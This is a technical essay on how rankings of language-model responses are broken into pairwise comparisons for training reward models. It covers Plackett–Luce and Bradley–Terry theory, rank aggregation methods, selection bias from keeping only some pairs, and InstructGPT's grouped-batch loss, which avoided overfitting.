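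An annotator with circular preferences must give up one of them to produce a ranking. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might submit A, B, C. The program then extracts the pair "A preferred to C", the opposite of what the annotator would have answered if asked to compare the two directly. Ties cause a similar problem. A person may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still notice that A is better than C. But a ranking that ties A with B and B with C must also tie A with C.

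Ranking also removes a check on the annotator's work. An annotator who compares each pair separately and answers at random will give circular preferences on average for a quarter of all sets of three responses, which a developer can detect. A random ranking of nine responses still produces 36 consistent pairs, so the developer has to compare it with another annotator's ranking, or with the same annotator's ranking of the same responses a week later. How often such rankings disagree shows how reliable they are in practice.

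### One mistake, several wrong pairs

Because the pairs all come from one ranking, a single misplaced response can mislabel several of them. Suppose the right order is A, B, C, D and the annotator accidentally ranks them D, A, B, C. A, B and C are still in the right order relative to each other, but D now beats all three, so three of the six pairs are wrong. In general, moving one response by $m$ places flips $m$ pairs, so one misplaced response can flip at most $K-1$ pairs.

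Kendall's tau distance, the usual measure of such damage, counts the pairs on which two rankings differ. It is 3 for the example above and 1 when two neighbours change places. Swapping the best and worst of K responses gives a distance of 2K−3, which is 5 of the 6 pairs when K is 4. An annotator who misreads the scale and ranks the responses from worst to best gets every pair wrong.

Dividing the distance by the number of pairs gives the fraction of wrongly ordered pairs, which can be compared across sets of different sizes. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, use this fraction to measure how well an algorithm has recovered the true order of a list. It is 0 when the two rankings agree completely, 1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0.5 on average for a random order. Moving a response from one end of the ranking to the other gives $(K-1)$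 wrong pairs out of $K(K-1)/2$, or a fraction of $2/K$. This mistake therefore affects more pairs in a longer ranking but a smaller share of them, falling from half for K = 4 to 22% for K = 9.

Kendall's tau distance counts every pair equally. Swapping two adjacent responses in a ranking produces a distance of 1 whether both are excellent or one is good and the other dangerous. The extraction program has the same limitation, since a stored pair does not record how far apart the two responses were in the ranking.

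### Merging the rankings of several annotators

Having several people rank the same responses can limit the damage from a single annotator's mistakes. The developer can merge their rankings into one order and then extract pairs, or extract pairs from each ranking and keep them all.

The builders of OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot, merged. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, describe a public dataset for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked the replies by dragging them into order. Each reply had to appear in three rankings. The team wanted a consensus because people's preferences vary a great deal and the chatbot was meant for general use. They used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman described in 1987. It works as follows:

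1. For every two responses, count how many annotators prefer each.
2. List the winning pairs by number of votes, with the strongest first.
3. Go down the list and accept each pair, unless it would complete a circle with pairs already accepted. Skip those that would.
4. Put first the response that no accepted pair places below another, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

In the team's example, two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, and two of three prefer A to B. These majority preferences contain no cycle, so the merged order is A, B, C.

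The third step matters when the majority preferences form a cycle, which can happen even though no single ranking contains one. Suppose that among nine annotators, four rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. Then seven prefer B to C, six prefer A to B, and five prefer C to A. Ranked pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third, so the merged order is again A > B > C. The extraction program will then store "A preferred to C", although five of the nine annotators prefer C to A.

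With only three annotators, every pair in a circle of three responses is decided 2–1, so the outcome depends on the order in which the program takes equally strong pairs. Kilcher and colleagues do not specify that order. The problem may have been rare in their data, because their published collection settings allow at most two replies to a message, and with two replies the method reduces to a majority vote. However, the settings changed during the project.

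Simpler methods can go wrong when responses resemble each other, as samples from one language model often do. The Borda count gives each response points for its position, for example 2, 1 and 0 for three responses. Suppose three of five annotators prefer A to B. Now add a near-copy of B that everyone ranks directly below B. A gets 2 points from each of three annotators, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of those three and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7, so adding the copy moves B into first place. Ranked pairs still puts A first, because A beats both B and the copy by three votes to two. Tideman's 1987 paper was about this problem in elections.

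The Kemeny–Young method chooses the order with the smallest total Kendall's tau distance to all the annotators' rankings. The order A, B, C has a total distance of 10 from the nine annotators' rankings, and the next best order, B, C, A, has 12. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compares several merging methods on rankings in which language models judged each other's answers. Kemeny–Young gave the closest and most stable match to human rankings, and merged rankings generally matched them better than single models' rankings did. This is only weak evidence about which method suits human annotators, who may differ from one another in other ways than language models do.

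### Keeping every annotator's pairs

Merging the annotators' rankings into one order discards the size of each majority. In the example with three annotators, merging gives the pair "A preferred to B" and no pair with the opposite preference, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the gap between the rewards for A and B. If the developer keeps all nine pairs, two favour A over B and one favours B over A. The best-fitting gap is then 0.69, which predicts that annotators will choose A two times out of three, as they did.

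*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) shows the difference on a larger scale. It merges 15,000 rankings of five versions of a language model with Kemeny–Young, and also fits the Bradley–Terry model to the pairs extracted from those rankings. Both methods produce the same order. The Bradley–Terry scores also show that the top version would beat the bottom one about 69% of the time, while the third would beat the fourth only 52% of the time. Pairs extracted from the merged order would label both comparisons simply as wins for the higher-ranked version. The agreement on the order is less informative, because chance has little effect on an order based on 15,000 rankings of five items, whereas a developer collecting training data may have only one or three rankings of a set of responses.

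Merging several annotators' rankings into one corrects errors. If three annotators each order a pair correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. Keeping every annotator's pairs corrects errors too, because two correct labels outweigh a wrong one in the training loss. Merging makes more sense when someone needs a single order for another purpose. Kilcher and colleagues also used their rankings for quality control and to select parts of the dataset, and they trained one of their chatbots only on the conversations with the top-ranked replies.

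They did not compare reward models trained on merged pairs with ones trained on all pairs. Reinforcement learning with their reward model improved the chatbot on some benchmarks but not others, while the gains reported for InstructGPT were consistent. They suspect this was partly because their annotators had ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's had ranked replies written by the model in training. The benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of merging.

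For a reward model, keeping the separate pairs seems like the better default, since a developer can merge them later but cannot recover the votes from a merged order. The harder choice is whether to pay for several rankings of the same responses at all. Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by only one annotator each, because of cost. The money for three rankings of one set of responses could instead pay for one ranking on each of three prompts, which gives the reward model more varied examples but leaves no way to tell a close call from a careless label.

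## When a ranking may be treated as separate pairs

Training on pairs extracted from a ranking treats each pair as a separate judgement, although the annotator made only one ranking. Statisticians call this practice rank-breaking. Whether it leads to the right scores depends on how people produce whole rankings. This is usually described with the Plackett–Luce model, whose central idea Duncan Luce published in 1959 and Robin Plackett applied to rankings in 1975.

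### How the Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking

The model describes a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those left, and continues until one response remains. Each response has a weight $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score. At every step, the chance of picking a response is its weight divided by the total weight of the responses still available. If response 1 comes first, response 2 second and so on, the probability of the ranking is

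$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

With K = 2, the annotator makes one choice and the product has one factor, $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, so their scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The weights add up to 7, so the annotator picks response 1 first with probability 4/7. That leaves weights 2 and 1, so response 2 comes next with probability 2/3. The order 1, 2, 3 therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or 38.1%.

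Rank-breaking gives a different number. Under Bradley–Terry, response 1 beats response 2 with probability 4/6, response 1 beats response 3 with probability 4/5, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 2/3. Their product is 16/45, or 35.6%. The table compares the two calculations for every possible answer.

| Answer | Plackett–Luce | Product of the pair probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 38.1% | 35.6% |
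| 1, 3, 2 | 19.0% | 17.8% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 9.5% | 4.4% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Circular | 0% | 17.8% |

Multiplying the pair probabilities assigns a 17.8% probability to circular answers, which no ranking can contain. These answers do not explain the whole difference, because removing them and rescaling the rest to add up to 100% raises the probability of the order 1, 2, 3 to 43.2%, which is further from 38.1% than before.

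The rest of the difference comes from the responses that the pairs share. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an equivalent version of the model, in which the annotator perceives each response's score plus a random error, with one error per response, and sorts the responses by the result. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. If the annotator undervalues response 1, that response is more likely to lose to both response 2 and response 3. In the example, response 1 beats response 3 in 80% of all rankings, but in 86% of those where it beats response 2 and 69% of those where it loses to response 2.

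Each pair taken alone still follows Bradley–Terry. Response 1 is above response 2 in three of the six orders, and their probabilities (8/21, 4/21 and 2/21) add up to 2/3, the same probability that Bradley–Terry gives. This holds for any number of responses, because the order of two responses depends only on their own perceived scores, and the difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry uses.

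### Why the pair loss still finds the right scores

The pair loss is the sum of one term for each extracted pair. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other, so the average loss over many rankings depends only on how often each response beats each other one. Each term is smallest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one. If Plackett–Luce holds, the true scores achieve this for all pairs at once. The method is therefore consistent, meaning that with enough rankings, the scores that minimise the pair loss approach the true scores, up to the usual constant.

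Ignoring the dependence makes the estimated scores somewhat less precise. Suppose annotators rank the same K equally good responses many times. For large samples, the variance of the estimated scores is proportional to $4(K+1)/3K$ for a fit to all pairs and to $(K-1)/(K-H_K)$ for a fit to the whole rankings, where $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$. For K = 4 these are 1.67 and 1.57, and for K = 9 they are 1.48 and 1.30. The pair fit therefore needs about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1, it needs about 5% more rankings to estimate the gap between responses 1 and 3 as precisely.

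Computing margins of error as if the pairs were independent is a larger mistake. For equally good responses, the true variance is $(K+1)/3$ times what that calculation gives, so the margins should be 1.3 times as wide for rankings of four and 1.8 times as wide for rankings of nine. Any test of whether a difference between two sets of results could be due to chance should therefore count each ranking, rather than each pair, as one independent observation.

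### The theorems of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved results of this kind for a simplified reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta = \theta^\top\phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response. In a language model, the features would be the output of the layers below the last one. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$, whereas they note that Ouyang and colleagues also trained the lower layers for InstructGPT. They further assume that a true $\theta$ exists, that the features and weights are limited in size, and that annotators rank exactly as Plackett–Luce describes.

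They analyse two ways to estimate $\theta$ from $n$ rankings. The full-ranking estimator chooses the weights that make the observed rankings most probable under Plackett–Luce. The pair estimator does the same for the extracted pairs under Bradley–Terry, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Both converge on the true weights. With probability $1-\delta$, and up to constant factors, their errors are at most

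$$\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_K^2\, n}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}$$

for the full-ranking and the pair estimator respectively. Quadrupling the number of rankings halves both limits. The constants $\gamma_K$ and $\gamma_2$ shrink exponentially as the possible spread of scores grows, so the guarantees weaken when some responses can be far better than others.

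Read literally, these limits favour the pair estimator, because the other one grows with $K^2$. Zhu and colleagues think this comes from a loose step in their own analysis. For a fairer comparison, they derive the variance that each estimator approaches as $n$ grows. For the full-ranking estimator, it is the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how much one ranking reveals about $\theta$. For the pair estimator, it is

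$$V = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[GG^\top]\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average curvature of the pair loss and $G$ is its slope for one ranking. If the pairs were independent, the middle term would equal $\Sigma$ and the formula would reduce to $\Sigma^{-1}$. By a general result in statistics, $V$ cannot be smaller than the variance of the full-ranking estimator, so whole rankings make better use of the data when the model holds.

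They tested this with simulated annotators who followed Plackett–Luce. Each response had three features, drawn at random along with the true weights, and the number of rankings ranged from 10 to 500. For K = 4 and K = 9, the errors of both estimators fell as the number of rankings grew. The full-ranking estimator had the smaller error, and the difference was larger at K = 9. This agrees with the theory, but we can't conclude from this which estimator works better with human annotators, because the simulated ones followed the model. A real reward model also has far more than three features.

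The convergence results are also limited because they give more weight to errors on the kinds of responses that the comparisons cover well, so the learned scores can remain wrong elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which always choosing the response with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons one collects. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of poorly covered responses solves the problem. Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty on drift in RLHF serves a similar purpose.

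*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett–Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that estimators based on full, marginal and quasi-likelihood are consistent when every item has its own score and the number of items grows. It also describes a trade-off between statistical efficiency and computing effort.

### Which pairs one can leave out

The argument for the pair loss assumes that the developer keeps every pair. Keeping only some of them, perhaps to save computing time or to pick the clearest contrasts, can distort the results because the pairs are chosen by their places in the ranking. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives the condition for avoiding this distortion. For any two responses, the odds of one beating the other among the kept pairs must equal the ratio of their weights.

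Selecting pairs can easily break this condition, as the example shows. Response 1 has weight 4 and response 3 has weight 1, so the odds that response 1 is preferred to response 3 should be 4 to 1, and the gap between their scores should be 1.39. The last column of the table gives the gap from fitting Bradley–Terry to all the pairs kept.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | Odds of response 1 beating response 3 | Fitted gap |
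|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| First place against each other place | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Last two places | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Neighbouring places | 2.75 to 1 | 1.07 |
| First against second place | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| First against last place | 8 to 1 | 2.08 |

If we keep only the first and last places, response 1 beats response 3 when the order is 1, 2, 3 (probability 8/21) and loses to it when the order is 3, 2, 1 (probability 1/21). When an annotator misorders two responses that differ in quality, the two usually end up close together in the ranking. Keeping only the extremes discards most of these mistakes, so the better response seems to win more reliably than it does. Keeping only neighbouring places has the opposite effect, because it retains most of the mistakes but drops many of the clear wins.

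Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that fitting only the pairs in neighbouring places is consistent only if all the scores are equal. In their simulations of up to 1,000 rankings of ten items, fitting all pairs recovered the scores about as well as the standard full-ranking method, while fitting only neighbouring pairs did worst.

*Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) gives the complete rule for which pairs to keep under Plackett–Luce. If a developer keeps the pair of place $k$ with any lower place, they must keep the pairs of place $k$ with every lower place. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so the response picked for place $k$ beats all the remaining ones at once. Keeping only some of those wins, depending on where the losers finish, lets later choices affect the record of an earlier one. The paper also proves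 that keeping only the pair of first and last place, in rankings of three or more responses, never gives consistent estimates for a broad family of models that includes Plackett–Luce and the version with normally distributed errors.

### Datasets with one best–worst pair per prompt

A developer might rank K responses to each prompt and train on only the best and the worst. This biases the comparisons, and the bias grows with K. Suppose one response has weight 2 and the others each have weight 1, so that it should beat each of them with odds of 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. Among first-against-last pairs, its odds against any of the others are K to 1, so it appears to win 80% of comparisons with rankings of four and 90% with rankings of nine.

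In these examples the better response still gets the higher score, but the gaps between scores are too wide, which allows too much drift during reinforcement learning. Increasing the drift penalty $\beta$ can only partly compensate, because selection does not widen all gaps equally. With weights 4, 2 and 1, selection widens the gap between responses 1 and 2 by 74% and the gap between responses 2 and 3 by 26%.

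This does not contradict the better results that Sun and colleagues got from widely spaced pairs, because they chose those pairs using an existing reward model's scores. The bias arises when developers use the same ranking both to select a pair and to label it. Developers can avoid it by showing the two responses to another annotator and using that person's answer as the label, even if it contradicts the ranking.

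Bias also matters less when data are scarce. With few rankings, an inconsistent method can have a smaller total error than a consistent one because its estimates vary less by chance. With more rankings, bias matters more. Khetan and Oh simulated rankings of 128 items in which only eight randomly chosen places were known exactly. A consistent fit kept improving as rankings were added, but a fit to the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not.

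### Incomplete rankings and unequal weights

The same rule applies to tasks that never ask for a complete ranking. A best-of-K choice is safe because it pairs first place with every other place. Asking for the best and worst of four responses gives a biased selection under Plackett–Luce, because it includes second against fourth place but not second against third. The bias is small. If one response has weight 2 and the other three have weight 1, the estimated odds are 2.1 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. Sorting the same four responses into a better half and a worse half gives 2.3 to 1.

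One remedy, which Khetan and Oh recommend, is to keep only the pairs in which one response has a known place and the other ranks below it. For a best-and-worst answer, these are the K−1 pairs that the best response wins, so the developer loses the information about the worst. The other remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with the answer. This is easy for the best and worst of four responses, where only two rankings agree, but for nine responses there are 5,040.

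When annotators mark ties themselves, the theory does not guarantee that dropping the tied pairs is harmless. Plackett–Luce gives ties a probability of zero, and Khetan and Oh's analysis assumes that the collector decides in advance which places the annotator reveals. Neither covers an annotator who ties two responses because they look alike.

Even with a complete ranking, Khetan and Oh give each pair a weight of $1/(K-p)$, where $p$ is the place of the winner. The first choice among four responses yields three pairs and the last yields one, although the annotator made one decision each time. The weights make every choice count the same. For four responses, the pairs won by first, second and third place get weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1. In their simulations, which revealed the top places of 128-item rankings, this weighting matched the full-ranking fit and did better than equal weights. By the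 large-sample calculation above, for equally good responses, the weighted pair fit is about 3% worse than the full-ranking fit with either four or nine responses, while the equally weighted fit is 6% worse with four and 14% worse with nine.

### When people do not rank as the model assumes

All these results depend on the distribution of annotators' errors. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia proved that when the errors are normal rather than Gumbel, keeping every pair is the only consistent choice. Fitting only the pairs won by the first-place response, which is consistent under Plackett–Luce, is then biased.

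The direction in which annotators rank also matters. An annotator might start from the bottom, repeatedly discarding the worst remaining response. One can model this by making each response's chance of being discarded proportional to $1/e^{r}$. With weights 4, 2 and 1, every pair keeps its Bradley–Terry probability, but the order 1, 3, 2 has a probability of 23%, compared with 19% under Plackett–Luce. A fit to all pairs still recovers a gap of 1.39 between responses 1 and 3, while a full-ranking fit that assumes Plackett–Luce gives about 1.30. The pair fit is therefore right in more situations, though the full-ranking fit is more precise when its assumption holds.

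Plackett–Luce also assumes that an annotator chooses the seventh-best response as carefully as the best, which people tend not to do. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small sets because people can hold only so much information in mind, and cite a recommendation to compare no more than seven options. Suppose an annotator picks the best response in the example as the model describes and then orders the other two at random. Response 2 beats response 3 in 57% of rankings instead of the 67% expected under the model, and response 1 beats response 3 in 71% instead of 80%, so the fitted gaps between responses are too small. Keeping only the pairs won by the first-place response would avoid this, but Khetan and Oh's weights would make it worse, since they give the most weight to the last and most careless choice.

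Preferences can also depend on which other responses are present. Plackett–Luce assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two responses stay the same whatever else is in the set. Near-copies can violate this assumption. Suppose A and B are equally good and A′ is almost identical to A. An annotator who sees the copies as one response ranks B first half the time and last the other half. The copies split the remaining first places, so B comes first twice as often as A, and a fit to only the top choices gives B a 67% chance of beating A. A Plackett–Luce fit to the full rankings gives 44%, and a fit to all pairs gives the correct 50%.

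Real rankings do not always fit the Plackett–Luce model well. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues also tested their methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They treated the full-ranking fit to all 5,000 as the truth, and a fit to all pairs came less close to it than in their tests on simulated data. They think Plackett–Luce describes the sushi rankings poorly, in which case the two methods need not give the same estimates.

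### Preferences that are almost certain

Another weakness appears when one response nearly always wins. Under Bradley–Terry, the probabilities for A against C and for C against B determine the probability for A against B. If $p_{AC}$ is the chance that A beats C, then

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(1-p_{AC})(1-p_{CB})}{p_{AC}\,p_{CB}}}.$$

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that a small error in one learned preference can greatly change the prediction for another. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, so both A and B are much better than C. The formula predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. If the model learns 99.99% instead of 99% for A against C, the prediction for A against B rises to 99.5%. (The paper's printed example gives 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.) If the model learns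 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%.

They prove that such sensitivity can be arbitrarily large when probabilities are close enough to 0 or 1. This applies to every model in which the preference depends smoothly on the difference between two scores, so replacing the logistic curve with another smooth curve does not help. Training only on first-against-last pairs makes the problem more likely because this selection pushes win rates towards 100%. Middle-ranked responses help because they link the extremes through less one-sided comparisons.

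According to Katkuri and colleagues, Xu and Kankanhalli also prove that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry. But that proof concerns the probability of a whole ranking. Reinforcement learning uses the scores, and a given set of scores implies the same pair probabilities under both models. Switching to a model fitted on full rankings therefore does not remove the sensitivity shown in the example.

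### What Bradley–Terry recovers when it is wrong

If people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, no set of scores can reproduce them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then finds the closest preferences that do follow the model. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

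They tested this on 16 simulated items with preferences that broke the Bradley–Terry model but had a known closest match. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached that match, and the average error in the predicted preferences fell from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. With preferences that did follow the model, it fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. More data reduces errors due to chance but not the error caused by using the wrong model.

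The preferences that Bradley–Terry can represent are those that could have come from drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently of each other, given the prompt. A dataset in which people create each preferred response by editing the rejected one strongly violates that independence, so Bradley–Terry may not fit it.

If no set of scores fits all the preferences, the reward model can only learn a compromise. Training on all pairs with equal weight then gives a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) six times as much influence on that compromise as a prompt with four (6 pairs).

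## Training a reward model on pairs from the same ranking

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain only nine texts, each of which appears eight times. A reward model with billions of weights can memorise texts that are repeated in training, so how a developer feeds in the pairs affects what the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem with InstructGPT and changed how they grouped the pairs. According to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), the later ALMoST project also trained on all the pairs in each ranking.

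### The InstructGPT loss

Ouyang and colleagues print their loss as

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ is the other response in the pair. $D$ is the set of all extracted pairs, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model with weights $\theta$ gives a response. The negative of the expression in brackets is the Bradley–Terry loss for a single pair, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs, and the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs in a ranking.

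The notation is loose, because K varies from prompt to prompt and an average over all pairs already divides by their number. What Ouyang and colleagues describe in words is easier to write as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\binom{K_n}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_n,y_w)-r_\theta(x_n,y_l)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and the inner sum runs over the pairs from prompt $n$. The loss is averaged within each prompt first and then across prompts. Lambert describes it in the same way.

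Suppose a reward model gives three responses scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and an annotator ranks them in that order. The pair losses are 0.474 for the first response against the second, 0.313 for the first against the third, and 0.474 for the second against the third. They add up to 1.261, an average of 0.420 per pair.

Training uses the slope of this loss to adjust the weights. Before division, the slope for each response's score is the response's predicted number of wins minus its actual number. In the example, the first response was predicted to win 0.62 + 0.73 = 1.35 pairs and won two, so training raises its score. The second won one pair, as predicted, so its score doesn't change. The third was predicted to win 0.65 pairs and won none, so its score goes down. Each update combines the effects of all a response's pairs into a single adjustment to its score, however many pairs the ranking contains.

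### Why shuffled pairs made the model overfit

Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data when they took the obvious approach of shuffling the extracted pairs from all prompts together and training on them in small batches. Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on data it has not seen.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" attributes the overfitting on shuffled pairs to the number of updates. If K responses are ranked together and the pairs are shuffled, each response can be used in K−1 separate updates, or eight when K is 9. The reward model overfitted when it was trained on the data more than once, and shuffling repeats responses within a single pass.

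The likely mechanism is memorisation. Suppose an annotator ranks response B first out of nine. B then wins all eight of its pairs, which are scattered through the shuffled list. The first update that includes B raises its score, partly by teaching the model general features of good responses and partly by fitting B's exact wording. In later updates the model can predict the winner just by recognising B. Memorising one score for each of the nine responses is enough to fit all 36 pairs, because pairs from one ranking never contradict each other. The training loss can therefore fall even though the model has learned little about responses to other prompts.

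Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by making all the pairs from a prompt a single element of a batch, so the model sees each response in only one update per pass. They report that this stopped the overfitting and "much improved" accuracy and log loss on held-out data. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and log loss is the average of the same negative logarithm that training uses. They give no figures for the improvement.

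Log loss can get worse even when accuracy does not, because a model that memorises tends to produce wide gaps between scores. If it ranks a pair the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31 with a score gap of 1 and 5.01 with a gap of 5.

The rest of the training setup fits their explanation. The reward model had 6 billion weights and was trained on about 33,000 prompts in batches of 64. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by up to 50% made little difference, but additional passes over the data quickly raised the loss on held-out data. Ziegler and colleagues also made only one pass, to avoid overfitting to a small amount of human data.

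Grouping also reduces the number of updates. A pass through 33,000 prompts in batches of 64 prompts takes about 516 updates. With batches of 64 shuffled pairs, it would take about 3,100 updates if every prompt had four responses, and 18,600 if every prompt had nine. The result Ouyang and colleagues report does not separate the effect of repeating each text from the effect of making more updates.

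Dividing the loss by C(K,2) would not have solved the problem by itself. If the pairs stayed shuffled, each response would still take part in K−1 updates, and the division would not make those updates much smaller. Ouyang and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has almost no effect. The weighting does keep prompts with many responses from dominating, and Lambert presents it as part of the remedy.

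When several annotators rank the same responses and the developer keeps everyone's pairs, those pairs also belong in one batch element because they repeat the same texts. If the developer shuffles the pairs before setting some aside for testing, the test pairs will contain responses that the model has already trained on, and memorisation will inflate its test accuracy. Holding out whole prompts avoids this. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues went further and used only prompts from customers whose prompts they had not trained on.

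Another way to avoid repeating texts is to put each response in only one pair. A program could split nine responses at random into four pairs, leaving one response out. Because the split ignores the annotator's order, it does not bias the comparisons. But it discards 32 of the 36 possible pairs. Grouping keeps all 36 and needs hardly any more computation.

### Scoring each response once

Running the reward model on a prompt and a response takes billions of operations, while subtracting one score from another takes a single one. A program that keeps a ranking together can therefore score each response once and reuse the scores for every pair:

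```
for each batch of 64 prompts:
    total = 0
    for each prompt x with responses y[1..K]:
        for i = 1 to K:
            s[i] = score(x, y[i])            # the expensive step
        sum = 0
        for each pair where y[w] beat y[l]:
            sum = sum - log(sigmoid(s[w] - s[l]))
        total = total + sum / (K*(K-1)/2)
    update the weights to reduce total / 64
```

Ouyang and colleagues write that processing all pairs from a ranking of K responses together takes K forward passes (runs of the network from input to output) instead of C(K,2). The C(K,2) figure counts one pass per pair, but the model has to score both responses in each pair, so processing the pairs separately means scoring responses K(K−1) times.

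| K | Each response scored once | Paper's count for separate pairs | Responses scored for separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 36 | 72 |

For nine responses, scoring each response once reduces computation fourfold by the paper's count, or eightfold by the number of times the model scores a response. In general, it reduces the number of scorings by a factor of K−1, where K is the number of responses. It also saves computation in the backward pass, which works out how each weight affected the scores, because each response needs only one backward pass.

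The drawback is memory use, because in the simplest implementation the program has to hold the results for all the responses in a batch until it has computed the loss. A batch of 64 prompts with nine responses each contains 576 responses, which supply up to 2,304 pairs. A developer with less memory can put fewer prompts in a batch.

Scoring each response only once and putting all the pairs from a ranking in one batch element are separate improvements, although the same code achieves both. A program could group the pairs this way and still score both responses again for each pair. Apart from rounding and any randomness in the network, it would compute the same update, only more slowly. The computational saving therefore does not explain why the model stopped overfitting.

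### How much weight each prompt should get

Dividing by C(K,2) gives every ranking equal weight. Otherwise, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

Giving each ranking equal weight is a good default when the number of responses depends on the kind of task. For example, if annotators rank nine answers to each short factual question but only four answers when the answers are long essays, a reward model trained without equal weighting would mostly learn what makes a short answer good, because short answers are easier to rank in bulk.

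But equal weight ignores the extra information in a longer ranking. The best weighting can be calculated for the simple case in which the responses to each prompt are equally good and the same scoring rule holds for every prompt. Because pairs from one ranking share the annotator's errors, the combined noise in their slopes is (K+1)/3 times as large as it would be for independent pairs. Dividing the sum of the pair losses by K+1, which is proportional to this factor, therefore gives more precise scores than dividing by K(K−1)/2, and is the best weighting in this case. The table gives the resulting weight of a prompt relative to one with four responses.

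| K | No division | Divided by C(K,2) | Divided by K+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

By this calculation, a nine-response prompt should count three times as much as a four-response prompt, compared with the same amount under equal weight and six times as much with no division. The figure of three is only a guide, because real responses differ in quality and annotators may get careless towards the end of a long ranking. If people rank nine responses much less carefully than four, it probably overstates the value of long rankings.

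The choice of weighting matters most when a dataset mixes single comparisons with long rankings. With equal weight per prompt, the one pair from a two-response prompt counts as much as all 36 pairs from a nine-response prompt, so one careless click can affect the reward model as much as a whole ranking. Dividing by K+1 instead, where K is the number of responses, gives that pair about 3.3 times the weight of each pair from the nine-response prompt. Equal weight per prompt is also wrong when a developer deliberately collects more responses for prompts that matter more, such as medical questions, because it cancels the extra emphasis. If all prompts have the same number of responses, the choice doesn't matter, because the division only multiplies the whole loss by a constant.

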